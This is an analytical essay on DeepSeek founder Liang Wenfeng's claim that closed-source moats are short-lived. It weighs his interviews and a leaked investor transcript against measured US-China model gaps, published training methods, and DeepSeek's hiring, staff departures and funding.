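# Liang Wenfeng and other Chinese AI leaders on why closed-source advantages are temporary

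## What Liang Wenfeng said in 2023, 2024 and 2026

Liang Wenfeng is the founder of DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that trains large language models and publishes them for anyone to download. He grew up in a small city in Guangdong, where his father taught primary school, studied AI at Zhejiang University, and made his money in finance. In 2015 he founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades on mathematical models. Its assets under management passed 100 billion yuan in August 2021, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025). The fund also bought AI chips early. Yu Lili (于丽丽) wrote in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that its first computing cluster held 1,100 graphics processors and its second about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000. DeepSeek started in 2023 with the fund's money, some of its staff and the use of its machines.

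In July 2024 Liang said that secrecy protects the maker of a disruptive technology only briefly, and that DeepSeek's own protection was its team. The main sources for his views on the subject are a press interview in 2023, another in 2024, and the leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in 2026.

A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's position. A closed-source lab tries to get one through secrecy. It keeps its methods and its model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model processes its input) private, and sells access only through an app or a programming interface. A lab that releases open weights publishes those numbers, so anyone with the hardware can run the model. Liang, like most people in the industry, calls this "open source", but the term overstates how much is released. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI战略重大转变*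 ("OpenAI's major change of strategy"), notes that companies such as Meta and Mistral release weights and code under a licence but keep their training data private. Compute means the chips and running time available for training and serving models.

### May 2023: no crushing lead

Waves (暗涌), an outlet of the Chinese business publisher 36Kr, ran the first interview on 23 May 2023, the month High-Flyer named its new AI company. The interviewer suggested that start-ups had missed their chance now that the big companies had all decided to build language models. Liang disagreed, saying that neither the big companies nor the start-ups could soon build a technical lead large enough to crush the others. OpenAI had shown the way and the models were all based on published papers and code, so he said both kinds of company would have their own models by the following year at the latest.

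That forecast held. A year later, Waves counted seven Chinese start-ups with large models, besides ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. But the forecast was narrower than the claim Liang made in 2024. It was about companies that all drew on the same public literature, and did not cover a lab that stops publishing.

Liang distinguished copying a model from doing research. He said a company can copy an existing model cheaply by using public papers and code, with a few training runs or just some further training of a model that somebody else has released. Research needs more compute and better people because it takes many experiments and comparisons. DeepSeek planned to do both, replicating GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while studying what nobody yet understood about it. It also planned to share most of its results, so that even a small app could use large models at low cost and a few companies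 would not monopolise the technology. Liang gave this reason for openness before he said anything about closed source and moats.

### July 2024: the sentence about moats

By the second interview, which Waves published on 17 July 2024, DeepSeek was well known in the industry. In May it had released its DeepSeek-V2 model at one yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The start-up Zhipu AI cut one of its prices five days later, ByteDance lowered the price of its flagship model to match DeepSeek's, and the other internet giants then cut theirs too.

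DeepSeek had also published the design behind the low price. It was a new form of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. The interviewer asked where DeepSeek's moat would come from if it gave its innovations away, since it was a business and not a public research institute, and whether others would quickly copy the attention design.

Liang said, in the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, "In the face of disruptive technologies, moats created by closed source are temporary." He added that secrecy could not stop others from catching up even with OpenAI. DeepSeek therefore placed its value in its team.

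The Chinese text from 暗涌Waves is a little stronger than this English. Liang calls the moat 短暂, which means lasting only briefly. Another translator, Cosmia Nebula, chose "short-lived", which is closer than "temporary", as "fleeting" would be, because something temporary, such as a twenty-year patent, can last a long time. His verb for what rivals do to OpenAI, 赶超, combines "catch up" and "overtake", and both translators kept only the first meaning. Chinese speakers often use the compound loosely, so the word alone is not a firm forecast. Still, Liang said later in the interview that OpenAI was no god and could not always be in the lead, which suggests that he did have overtaking in mind.

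He also limited the claim to disruptive technology. Presumably he meant a field that is still changing fast, where secret methods lose their value as new ones replace them. He did not explain this or say how many months or years an advantage might last.

People who quote the sentence usually leave out what Liang said a few minutes later. The interviewer asked whether technology could create a real gap at all, given his view that it holds no absolute secrets. Liang answered that technology has no secrets, "but replication requires time and cost." He gave the example of Nvidia's graphics chips, which in theory contain no secrets and are easy to copy. But a rival needs time to build a team and then chase the next generation of chips, so "the actual moat remains quite wide."

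This changes the meaning of the famous sentence a good deal. Any single secret may leak or lose its value within a year, but a company that keeps producing new ones fast enough can stay a year ahead, as Nvidia had done. Liang's claim therefore allows for a leader that nobody catches, provided the lead comes from speed, people and resources rather than secrecy.

His answer about moats also combines four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others. The claim that secrecy only delays competitors applies to every AI company, and we can test it by checking whether rivals have caught up. Liang's only evidence was OpenAI, and in July 2024 it was not yet clear whether its lead would last. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, he said, and getting less out of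 their data doubled it again.

Liang's claim that the team is the moat is about DeepSeek in particular. He said its people grow through the work, gather know-how (practical knowledge that papers do not fully convey) and form an organisation that can innovate. Publishing papers does not give competitors that organisation.

His third claim, that a company loses nothing by publishing, follows only in part from the other two. Even if rivals would make the same discoveries anyway, a paper saves them some months, and those months are worth money to a company that depends on selling its model. DeepSeek did not depend on that in 2024, because High-Flyer funded it. Liang also said that providing cloud services was not its main goal, so the claim was easier for him to make than it would have been for OpenAI.

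The last claim is that openness attracts talent. Liang said engineers feel a sense of achievement when others follow their work, and he described open source as more of a cultural act than a commercial one. When the interviewer noted that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed source, he replied, "We will not change to closed source," and explained that having a strong technical ecosystem came first. The interview reached a much wider audience in January 2025, when DeepSeek's models set off a fall in American technology shares and Fortune (2025) gave Liang's account of the moat its own heading.

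### May 2026: the investor meeting

Liang gave his third account, which he did not intend for publication, in a nearly four-hour talk with potential investors on 20 May 2026. The host asked them not to share recordings or sensitive figures, but a transcript spread on Chinese social media in July. Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript was authentic. Liang did not confirm it either.

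Speech-recognition software produced the text without telling the speakers apart. In one passage labelled "investor", someone thanks Liang and gives up the floor, and someone else begins a technical question in the same paragraph. The software also garbled names. "Office" and "MIS" are almost certainly Opus and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic. Chinese outlets then edited the text in different ways. Sinocism (2026) translated a lightly edited version. Tencent Tech sorted 118 of Liang's remarks by subject, and Wu translated that version into English in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*. Wu noticed a remark in which Liang seems to call *not* open-sourcing a concession to others, and suspected an error. In a fuller Chinese text, open-sourcing is the concession, which fits the surrounding remarks.

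So the gist is probably sound, but no argument should depend on the exact wording. The press coverage adds little independent confirmation. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) relies on the state-owned outlet Yicai, which worked from a transcript. The best evidence that the text is genuine is indirect. Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (August 2026).

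He had not changed his mind about closed source. In the transcript, he says that DeepSeek will keep releasing its models and that the strongest one may be among them ("likely", in Reuters' wording). He sees no necessary benefit in closing a model and says he cannot tell what ByteDance gains by keeping its own closed. He also denies that DeepSeek keeps a better model for its own service, saying that the company runs the same model it releases.

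Liang's argument about cost had changed. In 2024 he had said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing. In 2026, with investors listening, he explained when that is true. DeepSeek sets its prices so that a server earns back its purchase price in ten months. He called this a sixfold profit, which fits a server that runs for five years, or six ten-month periods. Other companies may download the model and sell access to it, but they find it hard to run as cheaply, so they have no margin left at that price. He conceded that openness would hurt if DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, because a host with twenty times DeepSeek's costs could still undercut it. Open release is therefore free for a company that runs its models more cheaply than anyone else and does not charge too much, which is a much narrower claim than the one he made in 2024.

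His larger reason is the size of the market. He told the investors that an ordinary software product might bring in a few billion dollars a year, and that a company that gave it away would keep only a fraction of that. AI might come to a tenth of the world's GDP, which he said was too much for any one company to keep. He argued that a company aiming for 5% of world output would lose to one content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%, until the share became too small to keep a company alive. He said OpenAI began by believing it could monopolise the field and would therefore face one challenger after another. He offered the percentages as illustrations, not estimates.

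The weakness of this argument is that it assumes Liang's 2024 claim that closed-source advantages are temporary. A modest company can undercut a greedy one only if it can build something about as good. If secrecy did hold rivals off, the greedy company could charge what it liked, however large the market. Restraint also doesn't obviously require openness, since a closed company can set low prices too. Liang partly answered this second objection by saying that a company needs some mechanism that limits how much it can take. Published weights would be one such mechanism, because anyone can host the model and undercut an owner who raises the price too far.

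Liang said Anthropic's advantage in coding agents (AI systems that write and test software with little supervision) came from having started first and would soon be gone. In the long run, he expected AI companies to differ only in what their service costs, how early they have it, and how pleasant it is to use. He still counted a lead of a few months as a real difference.

By 2026 Liang had revised his view of Nvidia, his earlier example of a company with a wide moat. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. Liang now thought this advantage was eroding quickly because AI can write much of the replacement code, though ChinaTalk found that he gave few specifics. He still saw Nvidia as ahead in the chips themselves, estimating that it took four of Huawei's newest to do the work of one of Nvidia's and that Huawei's arrived two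 years later.

In 2024 he had said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China, not money. He now told the investors that the main gap with the United States was in access to resources, not technical know-how. If he was right, a shortage of compute was holding DeepSeek back more than American secrecy was. The claim also served his interests, since the investors' money would go into buying chips.

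## How rivals catch up with a lab that keeps its methods secret

A rival can build a model with the same abilities as the leader's without knowing the leader's secret methods, because most of what goes into such a model has already been published. Nearly every large language model is based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI also published several standard training methods before it stopped describing its best models in detail.

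When the leading lab releases a product, it also shows competitors that the result is possible with today's chips, and often roughly what kind of method produced it. This matters because a research lab's hardest choice is where to spend its compute. In the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, an unnamed AI researcher says that most companies would drop the idea of redesigning attention before trying it, because they lack confidence. A rival's working product gives them that confidence. It can also push a lab to raise money. The Information reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had scared DeepSeek into raising outside money for the first time.

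After that, the follower has to find a method that works, running its own experiments until its scores on public tests approach the leader's. It may well end up with a different method. Most of the time and money goes into this stage. A release helps the follower more when the leader's technique is visible in use. For example, users can see that a model thinks for a minute before it answers, but they can't see a technique that halves the cost of training.

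### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts them as the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that scores rose with more training and more thinking time. The announcement did not include a description of the algorithm, data or rewards, and OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

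DeepSeek showed a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024 and published the finished one, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The abstract of the first version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model performed comparably to the December 2024 version of o1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but not to answer questions. They trained it on problems whose answers a computer can check, without giving it human examples of how to reason. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places.

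The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, scores each answer against the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the answer's reward, *m* is the group's average reward, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. *A* is called the advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the reward for format, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. A correct answer therefore counts for more when correct answers are rare, and the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model keep training stable.

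The older standard method, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, estimates the advantage with a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for the second model, which saves a lot of memory and compute.

Guo and colleagues tested the result on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Before this training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems on a single try. The trained model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9%, and 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. (The first version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, gave 71.0% for the single try.) The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it began to check and revise its own work without being told to. Its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added example conversations and further rounds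 of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. His statement is good evidence, since he knew both methods and had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, though OpenAI also suspected that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek was already working on this kind of training before September 2024, and its researchers had published the group-relative formula that February. They could still learn from o1 that such training was worth doing on a much larger scale.

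The low training cost reported for R1's underlying model can also mislead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That sum excludes earlier research and trial runs, which is where a follower would spend money searching for methods that work.

OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out. It released o3 in April 2025.

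### A published design: latent attention

DeepSeek published its attention design in May 2024, so rivals had the method from the first day, and we can use it to test the opposite case.

A language model writes one token at a time, and it uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Each attention layer has many "heads" that run in parallel. For every earlier token, each head needs a key (a list of numbers that determines how relevant the token is) and a value (a list that carries the token's content). The model stores these lists in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up scarce memory on the chips.

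DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short list of numbers per token, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values of all the heads, plus a small separate key that records the token's position. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 128 heads, ordinary attention would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head, or 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention stores 576 (512 for the list and 64 for the position key), or 1.8% as many. DeepSeek-V2, which introduced the design, used the same sizes. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, V3's 61 layers need about 9 gigabytes instead of about 512.

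The figure in the 2024 interview is more modest, at 5–13% of the memory that ordinary attention uses. The figures differ because they depend on the model used for comparison. Latent attention stores 576 numbers however many heads the model has, while ordinary attention stores more with every head. The ratio is 5% against an ordinary model with 45 heads of the same size, and 13% against one with 17. DeepSeek's V2 paper compared two pairs of models and found ratios of about 4% for the large pair and 14% for the small one, close to the interview's range.

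Few labs were still using ordinary attention. Many had several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory but reduces quality somewhat, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). With eight shared sets, a common choice, a layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. DeepSeek's 57-fold saving over ordinary attention falls to about 3.5-fold when compared with this setup.

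This may be why rivals did not rush to adopt latent attention. The Beijing start-up ModelBest used it in a small model, MiniCPM3-4B, in September 2024, four months after V2. Moonshot AI, another Beijing start-up, used it in its very large Kimi K2 in July 2025, 14 months after V2. The French company Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3 that December. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) offered a way to fit the design into existing models. Nobody outside the closed labs knows whether those labs use it.

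DeepSeek matched a secret method in four months, while a published one took more than a year to reach another lab's largest model. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the speed of copying depends at least as much on how badly rivals want a method as on whether its owner keeps it secret. They also support Liang's remark that replication takes time. He said in the same interview that the idea came from one young researcher, and that a team then needed months to make it work.

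### How far behind the followers are

In 2024, Liang described the gap as a fourfold need for compute, rather than in months or years. In the leaked 2026 transcript, his figures for the gap range from six months to two years, and he says Chinese labs are working with a twentieth of American compute. That range of times is too wide to be of much use, and outside measurements are better.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months.

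The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, giving equal weight to five subjects (CAISI, 2026). V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 points to V4's 800, which means it had roughly thirteen times V4's odds of solving a given task.

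On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI's figure differs because the gap varies from test to test. V4 scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100% on one set of competition mathematics, but 44% against 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages, and 32% against 71% on a set of hacking problems. Developers can tune a model for well-known public tests, even unintentionally, but not for tests they have never seen. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, so its figure deserves more trust, though CAISI is an agency of one of the competing countries.

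The UK's AI Security Institute found a somewhat shorter lag. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4 Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found a larger gap outside these narrow tasks. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.

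In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 led some observers to declare that China had caught up with the US in AI. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", in which he argued that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held. K3 ranked third on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and OpenAI's best, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 19.

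The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Hacking is one skill, and perhaps one that Moonshot did not train for, but the gap still means it was too strong to say that K3 had "caught up".

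The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026. It took 93 days to match an unnamed closed American model on one new index, but scored 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

All these figures count from the day a model goes on sale, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts it at under two months. One commenter there points out that Anthropic already had Mythos running internally in February 2026, while Moonshot probably released its April model within weeks of finishing it. The commenter estimates the true gap at about six months.

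### A steady lag and a growing gap

Liang's claim that secrecy only delays competitors survives these measurements. Chinese labs have matched every level that American labs reached, usually within a year. But the measurements also show a leader that nobody has overtaken in three years. American labs have kept finding new secrets, so that at any moment they hold roughly the last seven months' worth of progress. (More compute explains part of that lead, and secrecy only some of it.)

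A seven-month lag also leaves a follower further behind in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over seven months, that is a gap of about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

Progress has since sped up in at least one lab. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR did not use Epoch AI's index, but if the index also rose twice as fast, the same seven-month gap would equal about 16 points, and a follower would have to double its own pace just to stay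 seven months behind.

A follower's lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability grows. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a lag of six to ten months means the leader handles tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the follower's. At the faster rate, the newer lag of four to seven months means 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The two estimates cover overlapping periods, so this is an illustration, not a measured trend. But Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models suggest the same pattern. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed by four months on average but by eight points, which would take the frontier seven months to gain at 14 points a year.

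### The case for guarded secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued nearly the opposite of Liang's claim a month before Liang made it. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he wrote that better algorithms mattered about as much as more chips, and that they let labs do about three times as much with the same compute each year. American labs had stopped publishing their important algorithms, and he thought that if they also protected them from theft, the advantage could be worth ten to a hundred times as much compute. But he expected the key discoveries to leak to China within one or two years because the labs' security was poor. He also expected labs to run short of training text soon, and those that found a way past this to pull ahead of the others.

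The advantage from reinforcement learning on checkable problems lasted four months, and DeepSeek found the method without spying. At Aschenbrenner's own rate of a threefold gain a year, secrets must hold for about two years to give a tenfold advantage and about four to give a hundredfold one, so his forecast was demanding. A seven-month lead gives about a twofold advantage, and Liang's fourfold gap corresponds to about 15 months.

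These events do not test Aschenbrenner's recommendation, since no lab has guarded its methods as closely as he wanted. OpenAI sold access to o1 and said publicly that it was trained with reinforcement learning. A lab that kept its best model to itself would give rivals no such hint, and could use the model to speed up its own research. Aschenbrenner predicted that automated researchers would eventually make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, in which case even a few months' lead could be decisive.

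METR's estimate slightly supports his view, because it attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI that helps with the research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

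## Whether team and culture are the lasting advantage

If a secret method keeps a lab ahead for only a few months, the lab has to find the next method to stay ahead, and Liang thinks the ability to do that lies in its team. Researchers who spend months on a hard problem learn which ideas fail and whose judgement to trust, and little of that gets into a paper. A rival can build the same model from the paper, but it has to do its own research to learn the rest, and by then the first team is working on the next problem.

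The history of DeepSeek's attention design partly supports the idea that team and culture are the lasting advantage. DeepSeek's team has kept producing new methods, but it has not stayed ahead of other Chinese labs. Nine months after Moonshot AI adopted the design, DeepSeek released V4, which needs about a tenth of its predecessor's cache memory and 27% of the compute to run, according to Zimu AI (字母AI) in a TMTPost article on Liang's view of talent (July 2026). Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above V4.

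### How Liang hires and manages

In the 2023 interview, Liang said that High-Flyer hired for ability rather than experience, and that most people in its core technical posts had left university within the past two years. He argued that an experienced person immediately says how something should be done, while a newcomer keeps trying approaches until one fits the current situation.

His best example came from sales. One of the fund's two main salespeople had traded in German machinery, and the other had written software for a brokerage. They achieved nothing in their first year, but the fund set them no targets and waited. By his account, it became perhaps the only large private fund in China that could rely on selling directly to clients. He said many competitors tried to copy this and failed, because hiring novices works only if the company's culture and management suit them.

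By 2024 DeepSeek did not assign roles in advance. Liang told Yu that any researcher could use chips from the training cluster without approval and without a limit, and could recruit any colleague who was interested. Management added people and chips once an idea looked promising. Nobody on the V2 team had returned to China from abroad. Most were new graduates, late-stage doctoral students or people a few years out of university. Liang conceded that the top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but he hoped to train such people himself.

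In the leaked 2026 transcript, Liang says employees should have half their time free of assigned work and generally don't work overtime. ChinaTalk adds that the free half depends on available compute, a condition he had not mentioned in 2024. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, translated another passage in which he says half of the core researchers are labelling data, which means preparing the examples a model learns from. That leaves less room for free exploration than his other remarks suggest.

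### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

Outside evidence on DeepSeek's researchers comes mainly from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. It gives affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had worked or studied at an American one, 31 of them for just one year. This supports Liang's claim that a Chinese lab can manage with people trained in China.

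Their other main finding is evidence against Liang's view. DeepSeek's authors were "not so green after all", with a median of 249 citations. The 31 people who worked on all five papers, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, had a median of 501, compared with 338 for the people listed as authors on OpenAI's o1 system card.

The citation figures are doubtful, though, because the catalogue has probably merged people who share a name. The study lists Liang among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but Yu reports that Liang's background is entirely Chinese. The study also places some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. Such errors add other people's citations and foreign posts to a researcher's record, so the true share of home-trained authors is probably above 55% and citation counts are probably lower than reported.

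A June 2026 Hoover Institution update covers seven papers, up to V4, and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, the same number as on the first five. If the two counts are consistent, these are the same people, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. Author lists can include people who have already left, so this overlap doesn't show that all 31 stayed. Guo Daya, a Key Team member and core contributor to R1, left in March 2026, a month before V4 came out.

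### Who left

DeepSeek's V4 report lists nearly 300 names and marks ten of them as having left. Zimu AI points out that the ten had worked on base models, reasoning, image understanding and text recognition, so their departures affected every main line of research. *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody leaves DeepSeek to found a company", November 2026), an article on the investment news site PEdaily, reports when the best-known leavers left and where they went.

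| Researcher | Work at DeepSeek | New post |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | Early member | Head of Xiaomi's MiMo model lab, November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | Core author of the first large model | Tencent's Hunyuan model team, late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | Core researcher | Chief scientist at a self-driving company, January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | Core researcher on R1 | A head of agent work at ByteDance's Seed lab, April 2026 |

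According to Zimu AI, Xiaomi's founder personally recruited Luo, with pay of around ten million yuan a year. ByteDance's offers to the most sought-after graduates rose from about 1.5 million yuan in 2024 to over 6 million for some posts in 2026.

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so a company that pays this much for a DeepSeek researcher is presumably paying for what the papers leave out. The salaries are therefore good evidence both that know-how is valuable, as Liang says, and that a competitor can buy some of it.

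Liang replies that the advantage lies in the group. In the transcript, he says that DeepSeek's people are no smarter than other companies' and that what counts is how he organises and motivates them. He argues that clever people need a shared vision because they do not automatically work well together. On this view, Tencent gained Wang's skill but not the colleagues and habits that made it productive. V4 offers some support for this, since DeepSeek finished it after Luo, Wang and Ruan had left. But V4 isn't evidence of how well the company does without Guo, because most of the work must have been complete when he left.

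Losing ten people out of nearly 300 is also a small loss. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year, about 30 of them for Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), though a proper comparison would need to account for the team's size. PEdaily found that hardly anyone had left DeepSeek to start a company. It suggests this is because a lab with only two levels, Liang and the researchers, produces few of the senior managers who usually start companies.

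### Options and outside money

Liang relied on stock options (rights to buy shares at a set price) as well as vision to keep DeepSeek's team together. In the transcript, he called team stability the company's "only core interest" and its biggest risk. He thought any other problem would delay the company by a year at most. He said the recent financing had reduced the risk a good deal because employees now held large stock options. If the most senior people stayed, he expected the rest to stay too, even with smaller grants.

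Before 2026 those options had no market price, because DeepSeek had never sold shares to outsiders. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) ("DeepSeek raises 100 billion, a step closer to listing") attributes Liang's change of mind about raising money to the departures. 杨 (2026), in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* ("DeepSeek said to have completed its first outside round, raising over 50 billion yuan"), cites both the rising cost of compute and competition for staff as reasons for the raise.

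DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026 and raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) puts the company's value before the investment at about 367.5 billion yuan. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan "out of his own pocket". Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. Most investors bought into a partnership that Liang manages, which gives them no vote and locks up their shares for five years. Only a state AI fund, which put in 1 billion yuan, invested directly and got voting rights. In 2023 Liang had complained that venture investors wanted to cash out too soon to fund research, and these terms prevent such early exits.

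As part of the round, DeepSeek created new options equal to 5% of the company, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at the round's price. DeepSeek has a few hundred employees and does not share the options out evenly, but an even split among 500 people would give each 35 million yuan, less what they must pay for the shares. ChinaTechNews puts the top annual package for AI specialists in China at 20 million yuan, so anyone with a large grant would now give up a lot of money by leaving.

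The funding round may also have protected the team by discouraging investors from hiring its members. Tencent had hired Wang only months before it became DeepSeek's largest outside investor, and PEdaily argues that shareholders have no reason to unsettle a company they partly own. It reports that news of departures has been rare since the first round. ByteDance, which hired Guo, is not among the named investors.

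A second round followed in October. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) ("DeepSeek's second round revealed at 105.5 billion yuan"), citing The Information, puts the valuation at 615.5 billion yuan and says Tencent invested another 10 billion. PEdaily wrote in mid-November that some investors were still completing their investments. Registration records also list China Mobile, China Telecom and the social network Xiaohongshu as investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Liang still holds over 75% of the company, which plans to list in Shanghai, perhaps in 2027.

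The need for options weakens the claim that culture is the moat. If culture alone kept people from leaving, the company would not need to offer them billions of yuan in shares, and other rich companies can offer shares too.

Liang's account of the culture describes a small lab, and DeepSeek's growth beyond that size may strain the culture further. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026), DeepSeek said in June that it would at least double every department, and in September the head of its Harness team advertised about 150 openings. That team builds the software that turns a model into a working agent. Some of the new research posts require two years' experience and papers at leading conferences. A recruiter told Zimu AI that a strong CV had been enough a year earlier, but many posts now called for depth in one speciality. Liang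 told the investors that many departments needed a formal structure because work was getting stuck without one.

### Chips as the scarcer asset

In the same talk, Liang said that AI talent is not scarce. He compared the shortage to earlier ones of web programmers and pilots, and expected training to end it within a few years. He saw chips as the real bottleneck. A lab with little compute runs fewer experiments and its researchers learn less from them, so "the talent gap is essentially a compute gap", in Wu's translation.

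This does not flatly contradict the claim about the team, because groups that work well together can be rare even when trained individuals are plentiful. The team and chips also matter against different competitors. Alibaba and Tencent can buy at least as many chips as DeepSeek, so DeepSeek needs some other advantage over them. OpenAI has far more chips, so a good team can only narrow DeepSeek's gap with it.

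Liang's reasoning undermines the idea that know-how is a separate advantage. If researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments need chips, the lab with the most chips should also build up know-how fastest. DeepSeek's rise fits this explanation quite well. High-Flyer's early stock of chips let its young researchers try things that most of their peers could not. Liang argued in 2024, however, that if investment were enough, the big companies would already have made all the innovations. That shows chips are not sufficient, but it doesn't show that the team matters more.

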